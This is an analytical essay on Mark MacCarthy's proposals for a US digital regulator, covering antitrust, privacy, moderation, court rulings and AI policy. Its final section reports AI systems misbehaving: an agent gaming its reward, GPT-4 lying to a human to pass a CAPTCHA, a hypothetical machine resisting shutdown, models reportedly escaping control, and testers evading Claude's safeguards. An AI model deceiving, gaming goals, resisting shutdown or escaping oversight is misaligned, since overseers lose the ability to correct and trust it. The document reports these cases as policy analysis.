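# Mark MacCarthy on regulating digital industries and AI liability

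## MacCarthy's career and his case for regulating digital industries

Mark MacCarthy is an American writer on technology policy who worked for the US government, and then for industry, before he began to argue for regulating technology companies. In his main work, *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), he argues that Congress should place search, social media, electronic commerce, mobile app infrastructure and advertising technology under continuing public supervision. He calls these the digital industries and avoids the phrase "big tech" because he considers it too vague. *Key functions of a digital regulatory agency* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists the same five industries and provides for adding more as technology changes.

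### From industry advocate to advocate of regulation

MacCarthy has a doctorate in philosophy and a master's degree in economics. His Brookings biography, *Mark MacCarthy*, lists two government jobs, as an economist at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and as a staff member of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where he handled telecommunications, broadcasting and cable. On the committee staff, he worked for Representative John Dingell during the breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T, which shaped much of his later thinking. He then ran the Washington office of the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC, became a senior vice president at Visa, and headed public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group. He is now a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and an adjunct professor at Georgetown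 University. The book grew out of his Georgetown courses on privacy, competition and content moderation.

In his industry jobs, MacCarthy often told lawmakers that a proposed duty was unworkable or unnecessary. A 1998 law on children's access to online pornography gave websites a legal defence if they asked visitors for a payment card, on the theory that only adults have one. Speaking for Visa, MacCarthy (2000) told a federal commission that this theory was wrong because parents add children to their accounts and many teenagers have debit cards. A year later, Congress was considering whether card companies should block internet gambling. He argued at a hearing that responsibility belonged with the gamblers and casinos who broke the law (House Committee on Financial Services, *Financial Aspects of Internet Gaming*, 2001). He said that Visa relied on merchants to label their own transactions,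 and that dishonest merchants would stop labelling them. He added that Visa could not easily tell where a customer was, and therefore whether a bet was legal.

Visa did police its merchants for child pornography. In Senate testimony, MacCarthy (2006) described how an outside firm searched hundreds of millions of web pages a month for sites that sold it and took Visa cards. A bank that failed to drop such a merchant within seven days paid a fine, and repeat offenders could lose their Visa licence. One reason for the contrast with gambling is that Visa did not have to work out which of these sales were lawful. However, Visa was enforcing its own rules, with no regulator overseeing it.

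His testimony for SIIA is harder to reconcile with the book. In *How Data Mining Threatens Student Privacy*, MacCarthy (2014) told two House subcommittees that existing law and industry practice protected students well enough, and that a new federal law could stifle personalised learning. The law he was defending already limited school contractors to educational uses of student data, which is consistent with the similar limits he now wants for search and social media. But his warning about innovation conflicts with his later views. In *Regulating Digital Industries* (Brookings, 2023), the transcript of the book's launch, he calls the idea that regulation is the enemy of innovation an aberration of the last forty years, and says that broadcasting, airlines and pharmaceuticals all flourished under regulators.

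In the book, he calls for a return to "an older tradition of public oversight". Just Security's *Book Review* notes that he never says whether he regrets his work against regulation. The testimony is evidence of what Visa and SIIA wanted, and he may or may not have believed all of it.

Brookings also takes money from companies with a stake in his subject. It names AT&T and Microsoft as donors on the book's page, and Google, Amazon and Meta on a 2024 commentary, and it states that no donation influenced the findings. Most of these companies would face new duties under his proposals, so a bias in their favor would run against his conclusions. But Microsoft owns a search engine that could gain from rules forcing Google to share data.

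### What went wrong in the digital industries

MacCarthy's case for regulation starts with competition. He argues that digital markets drift towards a single supplier even when no company behaves badly. People join a social network because their friends are on it. Shoppers and merchants draw each other to the same marketplaces. A search engine with more users collects more data about which results people click, so it improves faster than its rivals. Economists call these network effects: each new user makes the largest service more attractive to the next one. MacCarthy told the Brookings audience that people like having a single supplier. If he is right, punishing a company for misconduct won't restore competition for long, because network effects will keep pulling the market towards one supplier.

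His second complaint is about privacy. He says search and social media companies collect and analyse enormous amounts of personal data "in ways that aren't really dictated by the underlying technology". In other words, they could run these services with less data but collect more because it suits their business.

Another problem MacCarthy identifies is information disorder, his term for harmful and illegal online material such as hate speech, disinformation and content that harms children. Platforms already remove much of it, but users often cannot find out why a post was removed or left up, and they have little recourse when the platform gets it wrong. MacCarthy counts this opacity as part of the problem. He emphasizes the documents that a Facebook whistleblower released in 2021, which included internal research on weak moderation and on harm to vulnerable teenagers. In his view, they "turbocharged"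 political support for regulation.

He insists that Congress has to treat the three problems together, because a fix for one can help or hurt another. Weaker monopolies might have less power to impose bad privacy terms, but strong privacy rules could deprive a platform of information it needs to catch abuse.

### Why he thinks antitrust is not enough

The United States usually responds to monopoly with an antitrust lawsuit, in which the government must prove that a company broke the law before a judge chooses a remedy. MacCarthy prefers rules written in advance. An agency tells dominant companies what they must do and checks that they do it, without first having to prove that they harmed competition. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, worked this way when it capped how many stations one owner could hold.

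Senator Elizabeth Warren once proposed simply breaking up the largest technology companies under a clear rule, after which "the market will discipline itself". MacCarthy, with AT&T in mind, calls this "a triumph of hope over experience". Warren has since moved towards his position and proposed a regulator of her own.

AT&T once ran both local and long-distance telephone service across most of the United States. Under a 1982 settlement of a government antitrust case, it kept the long-distance business and gave up its local networks. Swanson (2014), in *Lessons from the AT&T Break Up, 30 Years Later*, dates the split to January 1, 1984 and counts seven new regional companies, though MacCarthy said six at the book launch. Each regional company still had a monopoly on local lines, which long-distance carriers needed to reach their customers. It could have favoured one carrier over the others.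 To prevent this, the settlement required equal access for every long-distance carrier and kept the regional companies out of other businesses.

Judge Harold Greene enforced these requirements for about twelve years, with help from the Justice Department, the FCC and state utility commissions. In 1996 Congress gave the FCC the job of bringing competition to the whole industry. MacCarthy concludes that a breakup must be followed by supervision, which a court cannot manage without a regulator's support.

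The history supports the claim that the AT&T breakup needed supervision, but it is weaker evidence that every breakup would. AT&T's local networks remained monopolies after the split, whereas a Facebook forced to sell Instagram would immediately face a rival with an enormous user base. MacCarthy would presumably reply that network effects would concentrate the market again, but the telephone case cannot show whether that is true of social media.

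Regulators do not always push for competition either. Kramer's *A Lesson From the Landmark AT&T Breakup* (2022), which MacCarthy cites in support, describes how the FCC gradually let new carriers sell private networks to businesses in the years before the breakup. When those carriers tried to expand, the agency balked, and an appeals court had to push it back toward competition.

Opinions also differ on what the breakup achieved. MacCarthy says that competition in telecommunications "didn't work all that successfully". Swanson thinks the internet, mobile phones and cable changed the industry more than Washington did. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) compares patents by US inventors in the technologies where AT&T's Bell System was active with patents in similar fields where it was not. Patenting followed much the same path in both groups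 before 1982, but afterwards it grew 19% more in the Bell fields, or about 1,000 extra patents a year. This is decent evidence that the breakup helped innovation, but it can't separate the effect of splitting the company from the effect of the supervision that came with it, so it is consistent with both Warren's earlier view and MacCarthy's.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying other companies to make its search engine the default on their products. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The following month, in *Google's antitrust troubles demonstrate the need for a digital regulator* (Brookings, 2024), MacCarthy warned that even selling the Chrome browser might not help, because Google could pay the new owner to keep Google as the default. A judge would have to ban such payments and then, without a large staff,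 watch for new versions of them. MacCarthy also noted that US antitrust law does not generally oblige a monopolist to deal with its competitors. A court might order Google to share data as a remedy for some other violation, but an agency with the right statute could require data sharing from the start.

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. Citing new competition from AI companies, he let Google keep Chrome and continue paying for placement, though not for exclusivity. He also ordered Google to share some search data with qualified rivals over a six-year term, and left many practical questions to a technical committee. In *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case*, MacCarthy (2025) objected that the judge had not specified how to protect the people whose searches Google would hand over. He wanted an explicit order to remove identifying details while keeping the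 data useful, and a ban on rivals trying to identify users.

The ruling bears out his doubts about breakups. It also fits a longer pattern. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article in the University of Chicago Business Law Review, finds that since the Microsoft case courts have declined to split companies in complex technology markets and have supervised their conduct instead. MacCarthy thinks judges cannot do this superv­ision. In 2024 he dismissed the idea of leaving it to a technical committee as "just handwaving", though Mehta's committee could still prove him wrong. Because Congress has shown little interest in new competition law, he supports continuing the existing antitrust cases as a second-best option.

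### The rules he wants, and what they borrow from Europe

MacCarthy's model for competition policy is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. He wants to adopt three of its main tools.

- **Data portability** lets users take their data to another service. It resembles the rule that lets people keep a phone number when they switch carriers.
- **Interoperability** makes a dominant service connect with its rivals. Someone on a small social network could exchange messages with Facebook users without joining Facebook, and a merchant on a rival marketplace could reach Amazon's customers.
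- **A ban on self-preferencing** stops a platform from favouring its own products over those of the businesses that depend on it.

Each of these is more complicated than it sounds. In Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023), MacCarthy works through the example of portability. The EU's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gave people a right to move their data. European privacy regulators decided that this right covers what users provide and the record of what they do on the service, but not what the company infers about them. An email archive also contains other people's messages. The regulators let users move it without asking those people, but barred the receiving company from using the information to profile or advertise to them. The Digital Markets Act gives a similar right in order to help rivals compete, and those rivals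 would want to advertise to the same people. Such conflicts between privacy and competition are a large part of his case for a single agency.

Interoperability raises a similar question. The EU act requires it only for "basic functionalities", and a legislature can't say in advance whether Facebook's user groups, for example, would count. The requirement also applies only to messaging services, so MacCarthy's social media and shopping examples go further than the law he borrows from.

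MacCarthy follows the GDPR on privacy. Under the familiar American approach of notice and consent, a company publishes a privacy policy, the user clicks "agree", and the company may then do what the policy allows. Under the European approach, the company must have a legal basis before it collects anything. MacCarthy names three such bases: the service needs the data, the user has genuinely consented, or the company has some other legitimate interest. This shifts the burden from users, who rarely read the policy, to the company, which must justify its collection. Requiring that the service need the data addresses his complaint about needless collection. The legitimate-interest test is much looser, and its effect would depend heavily on how strictly a regulator read it.

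For content moderation, he relies mostly on transparency rules similar to those in the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms would have to explain their decisions to users and let them dispute removals. They would also have to assess the risks of harmful material on their services, say what they are doing about it, and give outside researchers access to their data. Platforms would still decide which lawful posts to remove, which is one reason he expected the rules to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment of the US Constitution.

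He also has some sympathy for stronger measures, which he says horrifies many of his progressive friends. Florida passed a law requiring platforms to carry political candidates and news organisations, and Texas barred platforms from moderating content by political viewpoint. MacCarthy thought the Texas law too vague to be constitutional, but he shared the worry behind both laws that one owner could tilt a whole network towards the politics they favour. In 2024 the Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts and treated a platform's choices about its main feed as protected expression. That makes such laws harder to defend, so his transparency proposals are the safer part of his plan.

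The Digital Services Act also exposes platforms to liability once they receive notice of illegal material. This differs more sharply from American law, where Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. MacCarthy would like the United States to adopt a version of the European rule.

He admires parts of the European system but complains that, under both EU acts, companies propose their own compliance plans and regulators can only accept or reject them, which invites endless rounds of paperwork. He has more hope for Britain's Online Safety Act because it lets the media regulator Ofcom write detailed rules and enforce them.

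## How the proposed digital regulator would work

MacCarthy wants Congress to create new duties on competition, privacy and content moderation, and to give one agency final authority over all of them. His main reason for a single agency is that these goals conflict, so the same people should weigh them against each other.

### Why he wants one agency

Data portability can move other people's messages along with the user's own, as when a user transfers an email archive. A competition regulator would want the transfer to be as complete as possible, while a privacy regulator would want to protect the other people. MacCarthy argued at the Brookings launch of his book that someone needs the authority to settle such disputes.

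Interoperability creates a similar problem for moderation. If Facebook has to exchange messages with a small rival, a user banned from Facebook could open an account with the rival and keep writing to people on Facebook. Safety and privacy conflict more directly over encryption. Breaking it would help investigators find abusive material, but it would expose everyone else's messages.

Christopher Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks interoperability could also improve moderation. Many people dislike their network's moderation but stay because their friends are there. If they could leave and still talk to those friends, networks would have to compete on moderation. Lewis admitted this is technologically difficult and wants an expert agency to study how it could work.

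In the Google search case, the Justice Department wanted Google to give its rivals data on what people search for and which results they click. MacCarthy thought this was the remedy most likely to produce a search engine as good as Google's. But in *Privacy protections in the Google search case* (Brookings, 2025), he called the department's privacy safeguards "woefully lacking".

The department would have required Google to remove personally identifiable information before sharing the data. MacCarthy replied that people can often be identified from what remains. In 2006 AOL released search records without names, and two reporters tracked down one of the users within days. The Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney showed that a zip code, a birth date and a gender are enough to identify 87% of American adults. AI companies would have a strong motive to identify people in the data, since a person's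 search history would help a chatbot tailor its answers.

Stricter privacy rules can make the data less useful, however. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires full anonymisation, which can mean adding so much noise (meaningless data) that useful patterns disappear. DuckDuckGo, a rival search company, complained that Google's proposed method in Europe would make the data useless for training a search engine. Google also has an incentive to overdo the privacy protection, because worse data would weaken its rivals.

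Under MacCarthy's compromise, Google would have had to take only reasonable measures to disguise its users, a standard he borrowed from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report. Auditors would check that rivals were not trying to identify anyone, and a rival that cheated could lose its access and have to destroy the data it already held. MacCarthy later faulted Judge Mehta for leaving this compromise out. He also wanted a privacy expert on the technical committee overseeing the remedy, because the department's list of required expertise did not include privacy. Mehta adopted that suggestion, and MacCarthy called it a small win for privacy.

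This is good evidence that the goals conflict and that competition lawyers can neglect privacy, but weaker evidence that a combined agency would do better. The FTC already handles both subjects, and MacCarthy would initially give it the new regulator's job. Yet the FTC told the court that the department's terms were consistent with the FTC's own privacy orders, a standard MacCarthy thought was far too low.

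In Britain, Ofcom oversees social media, the Information Commissioner's Office handles privacy, and the Competition and Markets Authority handles competition. The three regulators meet in a joint forum, but each makes its own decisions. MacCarthy summed up their attitude as "I'll tell you what I'm doing, but that's my thing." He gave no example of them undermining each other, so his criticism is based on conflicts he expects.

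MacCarthy thinks Congress has moved towards a better arrangement. Separate bills on competition, privacy and social media transparency each named the FTC as the enforcer, although nobody had decided to create a single digital regulator. He called this approach "almost accidental" and said it was the right one.

### The agency's powers and its route through the FTC

MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, describes a five-member commission that decides by majority vote and has no more than three members from the same party. His original design also barred the president from firing a commissioner without cause. He wanted that protection mainly because the agency would work close to decisions about what people see online.

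The digital regulator's main tool would be rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and then issues a final version that binds every company it covers. The FTC, by contrast, mostly enforces the law case by case, across the whole economy. MacCarthy thinks the digital industries need specialists who know the businesses and have experience writing rules.

MacCarthy would give consumer groups, academics and technical experts a special role, perhaps through technical committees, though he has no firm view on how to do this. He doubts that ordinary people could contribute much directly, because the subject requires so much expertise. Congress could add other goals later, such as diversity and local content, but he would not have the agency approve AI models.

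Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham have proposed creating a regulator straight away, as have Michael Bennet and Peter Welch. MacCarthy said he would support a new agency if Congress had the votes, but he doubted that Congress could invent a new set of rules and build an agency to enforce them at the same time. A new agency would also start slowly, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did. So he would begin with the FTC and move the digital work to a separate agency later.

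MacCarthy's precedent is the FCC. Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, an older transport regulator, power over telephone rates in 1910. In 1927 it set up a Federal Radio Commission for broadcasting, and in 1934 it combined the two jobs in the new FCC. This shows that Congress can place powers in one agency temporarily and later move them to a specialised one. But MacCarthy says that the Interstate Commerce Commission did nothing with its telephone powers for 20 years. If the FTC did the same, his temporary step could delay effective regulation by a couple of decades.

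### Objections to a separate agency

Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, would keep the work at the FTC. He argued at the launch that Congress created the agency in 1914 to correct market distortions, including monopoly and deception. It has long experience with competition and privacy, and he sees online disinformation as another form of deception. MacCarthy answered that one agency can't be both a general law enforcer and a specialist in search, shopping and social media, but said he would be content to leave the work at the FTC if it was going well. Leibowitz said he would take Warren's agency tomorrow if he could wave a magic wand. They disagree more about whether moving the work to a new agency is worth the trouble than about whether such an agency would be ideal.

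Leibowitz also worries about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. He thinks this happens more often at agencies that deal with a single industry. MacCarthy replied that people complain about capture but don't act as if they believe in it, since nobody wants to abolish the Food and Drug Administration. That is a weak answer, because a partly captured drug regulator could still be much better than none.

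He also pointed to the CFPB, which Congress created without assuming that banks would capture it. But he explained that Congress separated consumer protection from the existing industry regulator partly to prevent capture. His digital regulator would be an industry regulator with several missions, which is closer to the model Congress was trying to avoid.

His practical safeguards are better. Commissioners might serve ten-year terms, to make them less likely to treat the job as a step towards an industry career. Former staff could not work for companies on issues they had handled at the agency, or perhaps on any matter before it. MacCarthy made a similar move himself, from a congressional committee to corporate lobbying. He also argued that companies could capture a digital bureau inside the FTC just as easily, and Leibowitz had already conceded that this might happen.

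Harleen Gambhir, then counsel to Senator Warren, wanted several agencies to share enforcement. The Warren–Graham bill would let the FTC, the Justice Department's antitrust division and state attorneys general act alongside the new regulator. If the regulator's leaders lost interest, the others could still enforce the rules. Leibowitz agreed, and recalled that the FTC had fought successfully to keep its authority over some financial companies when Congress created the CFPB. He had worried that a future administration might not care about consumer protection.

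MacCarthy prefers exclusive jurisdiction because agencies that share power can issue conflicting orders and then spend a long time negotiating. His concern makes sense for writing rules, because a company needs to know which design is legal, but it is less persuasive for enforcing them. Congress could give the regulator sole power to interpret a rule and still let state attorneys general sue companies that break it.

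### Reception and the deadlock in Congress

The book was warmly received, though much of the praise came from friendly settings. Leibowitz, Gambhir and Lewis praised it as guests at the publisher's event, where Leibowitz said he agreed with 85 to 90% of it. The Columbia law professor Tim Wu called it an important contribution in an endorsement for Brookings. The 2026 handbook in which MacCarthy restates his design also includes an opposing chapter by Lawrence Spiwak. Layton lists that chapter in *Regulatory Agencies in the Digital Age* as "A poor case for a 'digital platform agency'".

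The fullest review, Just Security's *An Optimist’s Guide to Reining In Big Tech*, calls the book a "page-turner for policy wonks" and a timely blueprint. But the reviewer thinks MacCarthy underestimates partisan conflict. Both parties dislike how social media companies moderate content, but that isn't enough to produce a bill both can support, because many Republicans want platforms to leave more posts up and many Democrats want them to take more down.

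MacCarthy answers in the book that major reforms take several Congresses, and that recent competition and privacy bills had strong support from both parties before they failed. He wrote that reform was "not a question of if but when". His focus on transparency also helps its chances a little, because the parties could require platforms to explain their decisions without agreeing on what those decisions should be.

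Events so far have supported the reviewer. In September 2025 MacCarthy himself wrote that the failed competition bills of 2022 might have been the high point of the movement against tech monopolies. In July 2026 he was still saying that Congress should create the digital agency.

### What the courts allow

At the 2023 launch, MacCarthy said he expected transparency rules to survive First Amendment challenges, since lower courts had largely accepted those in the Texas and Florida social media laws. He also thought must-carry rules, which force a platform to carry certain speakers, had a chance. The Supreme Court had once upheld a law making cable companies carry local broadcast stations, and broadcasters still have to offer political candidates equal time.

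In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court returned both cases to the lower courts because those courts had not properly examined the full range of each law's applications. Sieff, Kumar and Gossett (2024) note in *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* that the orders blocking the laws stayed in place. The digital rights group EFF concludes that the government has very little power to dictate platforms' choices about their feeds, because the Court protected those choices. So the Court has not formally ruled out must-carry rules for social media feeds, but MacCarthy was too hopeful about them.

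His forecast on transparency has held up better. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* notes that the Court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to disclosure requirements. Under that test, the government can generally make a business disclose uncontroversial facts if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

Some of MacCarthy's proposals would require companies to give opinions as well as facts. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state requirement that companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The next month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In both cases the judges objected that California was making companies give opinions on contested subjects. MacCarthy's proposed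 risk assessments look a lot like the ones the court blocked. Requiring platforms to publish their policies should be legally safer.

The competition and privacy parts of his plan face less legal risk. Public Knowledge's *Platform Regulation After the Supreme Court’s NetChoice Ruling* argues that such laws should survive legal challenges if they do not target expression.

MacCarthy thinks judges have made the First Amendment too large an obstacle to technology policy, including laws to protect children online. But he opposed a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. In *The TikTok Ban Is Terrible*, MacCarthy (2024) called the law government censorship because Congress was excluding a company partly out of fear that it might spread disinformation and propaganda. He preferred to keep American users' data in the country,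 open the algorithm to inspection and have a regulator oversee the app.

But he wanted the courts to uphold the law because he thought judges should not overrule Congress and the president on a plausible national security risk. He made an exception for obvious pretexts, such as a law forcing the sale of CNN to punish its coverage. In Brookings' *Restoring an open internet requires softer China policy* (2024), he predicted that the law would survive, partly because the United States has long restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters. An appeals court upheld it in December 2024, and the Supreme Court did the same in January 2025. According to Schutzen's *TikTok on the Clock*, a restructuring deal announced in early 2026 spared the app from a full ban.

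### The end of agency independence

In 2023, MacCarthy and Leibowitz also expected the Supreme Court to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. MacCarthy said this would be "a huge disaster" and would force him to rethink some of the proposed agency's structure.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, giving no cause beyond a conflict with his administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could fire her, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that an agency exercises executive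 power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, so the president must be able to fire its leaders. MacCarthy's regulator would need at least some of these powers. In a separate case, the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new agency would not have.

A week later, MacCarthy called the decision misguided but said it would change little. Presidents already choose the chair of each commission, and the chair sets its priorities. That is why the FCC adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers under Obama and repealed them under Trump. He also noted that presidents could already fire the heads of the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, which still rely on expert staff. But he did see one serious problem, which is that the EU expects privacy regulators to be independent, so a weaker FTC puts the agreement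 on data transfers between Europe and the United States at risk.

MacCarthy's reaction is much calmer than it was in 2023, and he does not explain the change. His argument holds for an agency's broad direction, but he wanted independence mainly to protect specific decisions that affect online speech. A president who can fire any commissioner has much more control over those decisions. MacCarthy concedes this but says the president would still have to leave enough commissioners in office for a quorum, the minimum number needed to act.

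The FTC's recent history suggests that this is a weak restraint. Trump fired both of its Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the agency continued with only Republicans. At the 2023 launch, Leibowitz had taken comfort in the idea that even if commissioners had no job protection, a commission would have members of the other party to dissent.

The firings led some supporters of a digital regulator to consider other designs. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Knowledge Pushes for Digital Platform Regulator* describes a discussion of an ordinary executive agency and a research body without enforcement powers. MacCarthy still prefers a bipartisan commission because a single administrator under the president would offer no extra protection.

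Congress could strengthen MacCarthy's design with quorum rules and supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service suggests, so that the majority party would need the support of at least one member of the minority party. On his five-member commission, that would take four votes. The rule would have to count all five seats, including empty ones, or a president could get around it by firing the minority members. But two commissioners could then block any rule, and the parties disagree about whether platforms remove too much or too little content.

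## Which AI rules he supports and how he judges extreme risks

In 2023 MacCarthy wanted government to regulate how companies use AI and leave the models alone. By July 2026 he wanted government to license the most capable models, a large addition to the rules on uses, which he still supports.

### Regulating uses of AI

At the Brookings launch of his book in November 2023, MacCarthy said that the costs and benefits of AI appear "almost entirely at the application level". He therefore wanted sector agencies to regulate AI in the activities they already oversee, and he called the idea of an agency for AI as such "a red herring". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would deal with biased lending, the FTC with fraud, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with biased hiring.

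His digital regulator would be one more sector agency. In *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, MacCarthy (2023) says it would, for example, pursue online sellers whose pricing algorithms colluded and make social media companies cover AI-generated material in their risk assessments. It could also demand a legal basis for taking training data from online services. Italy's privacy authority showed how strong that last power can be when it barred ChatGPT from the country in 2023 until OpenAI dealt with its objections. But the regulator would not decide whether a general-purpose model was safe to release.

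MacCarthy didn't think existing law was enough. In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he backed a proposal by his Brookings colleague Alex Engler to give sector agencies new powers. Companies would have to disclose when they use AI and let people correct their data and opt out of automated decisions. Agencies could inspect models and training data, and could require a system to be accurate overall and for legally protected groups.

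The accuracy rule would catch only some algorithmic bias. US discrimination law also recognises disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group much more than others. A hiring tool could be equally accurate for men and women and still reject far more women, and an accuracy rule wouldn't determine whether that is acceptable.

Some harms, such as manipulation in political campaigns, fall outside existing law. MacCarthy wanted Congress to regulate these harms whether or not AI was involved. The measures he listed were a national privacy law, sponsor labels on online political ads and transparency rules for platforms.

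Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argues the opposite, calling for a specialised body that would identify the risks of an AI service, draw up a code of conduct with industry experts and penalise companies that broke it. It warns against mistaking the separate decisions of sector agencies for a national policy, and points out that those agencies rely on statutes written for an industrial economy.

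MacCarthy's approach is stronger on lending and hiring, where the law already defines discrimination and the agencies know the industries, than on dangers that don't belong to any one sector. If a chatbot helps someone design a pathogen, it isn't obvious which of his agencies should have prevented it. At the launch, he said he wasn't sure that having a regulator approve models made sense, but that if it did, a body derived from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, could do it.

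In Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* (2023), MacCarthy also warned that licensing limits experimentation and helps large, established companies dominate. China chose licensing anyway, and three of the first five companies it approved were startups. MacCarthy thought China might have found a way to get the safety benefits without shutting out newcomers, though five approvals are very little evidence.

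### A technical agency to test models

By March 2025 he had accepted that some risks have to be managed in the model itself. The risks he named in Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) were help with biological and chemical weapons, persuasive disinformation and hacking. He asked Congress to make permanent the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up temporarily inside NIST. Companies would bring their models to it voluntarily, and it would tell the public what the models could do and how well their safeguards worked.

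He cites NIST's testing of facial recognition as a precedent. Since 2017 NIST has tested algorithms that developers choose to submit and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and races. The rankings let buyers compare products, which gives developers a reason to improve. NIST had begun similar work on language models. In November 2024 it published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which researchers got around the model's safeguards with publicly available methods.

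The comparison with facial recognition is only partly apt. A police department that buys an inaccurate system suffers from its mistakes, but a company that buys a chatbot for customer service loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. The company's buying decisions therefore put little pressure on the developer to prevent such misuse. The public would learn of the risk from voluntary testing, but the institute couldn't stop the model's release.

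The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacCarthy wanted Congress to make it permanent, but Congress did not. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* noted in spring 2026 that CAISI still lacked a statute and adequate funding.

### Existential risk and moral status

In the same March 2025 commentary, MacCarthy called the risk of AI destroying humanity "speculative and distracting". He took it more seriously four months later, in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

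His argument there starts from the view that AI models are tools with no purposes of their own. Developers have to give them goals and often describe those goals badly. In one well-known case, developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing game, assuming this would teach it to win. It went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

A system can also adopt dangerous subgoals, which are steps towards the goal that nobody asked for. Researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by hiring a person. The model pretended to be a human with impaired vision, although the researchers had not told it to lie. Staying switched on is a useful subgoal for almost any task. MacCarthy illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine that makes paper clips. The machine takes resources from everything else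 and fights the people who try to stop it because they threaten its task.

None of this requires the machine to be conscious or have free will. This improves on his March commentary, which associated existential risk with conscious, independent machines out of science fiction. He concluded that building generally intelligent systems before making progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people actually want, would be "extremely risky".

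But he thought such systems were remote, so policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. His main evidence was a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. He added that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The newer reasoning models had improved mostly in science, maths, logic and coding, where developers can check the answers, and Apple researchers had found that the models failed on harder versions of simple puzzles. He saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of "a normal human technician".

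The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it asked whether scaling would be enough, not when general intelligence would arrive. A researcher could doubt scaling and still expect another method to work soon. MacCarthy's own account of superintelligence also involves AI systems improving themselves. To do that, they need to be good at AI research, and the gains in coding and maths that he played down are the ones that help most.

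He also wrote that AI firms were "not very close" to building a system that could threaten people. A year later, in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy described incidents that undercut this claim, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their developers' controls and attacked other organisations. These incidents show that a system can slip out of control and do damage without being generally intelligent, though they don't show that agents can do a technician's research.

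His remark about technicians may have been fair to the agents of July 2025. But it gave little indication of how fast agents would improve, so it didn't show that there was "still plenty of time" to solve alignment. His other claim, that alignment has to come first, doesn't depend on the timing. A shorter timeline makes alignment more urgent and removes his main reason for ranking existential risk below other problems.

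He set similar priorities for AI welfare. In Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025), he rejects the idea that only living brains can think. His conditions for moral status are general intelligence, consciousness, reasoning, self-awareness, agency and social relations, and he treats it as a matter of degree. He thinks AI models might eventually rank above animals and below people. For now, he argues, they have only the goals people give them, so unlike Anthropic, he would not pay for an AI welfare researcher. Yet he warns that once society depends on robot slaves, it may refuse to give them up. That is a good argument for starting the research early, and he doesn't really answer it.

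### The two bills he backed in June 2026

In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) urged Congress to move two bills at once. They cited a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which Americans were the most worried about AI. Carl Schonander is a former diplomat who, like MacCarthy, once worked for SIIA.

The first bill, the Great American AI Act, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it. Developers would have to write and carry out plans for dealing with these risks before releasing a new model. CAISI would develop voluntary standards and receive $100 million a year for testing. The draft also requires outside audits, and CAISI would run the network of approved auditors. The bill was still a discussion draft in late July.

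The second is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats. It covers organizations that deploy AI, such as a lender that uses it to judge applicants. These organizations would have to assess how their systems affect consumers and try to remove or reduce any harm that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone's life. The FTC would enforce it. Wyden and Clarke had reintroduced the bill, but Congress had not passed it. Both proposals will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

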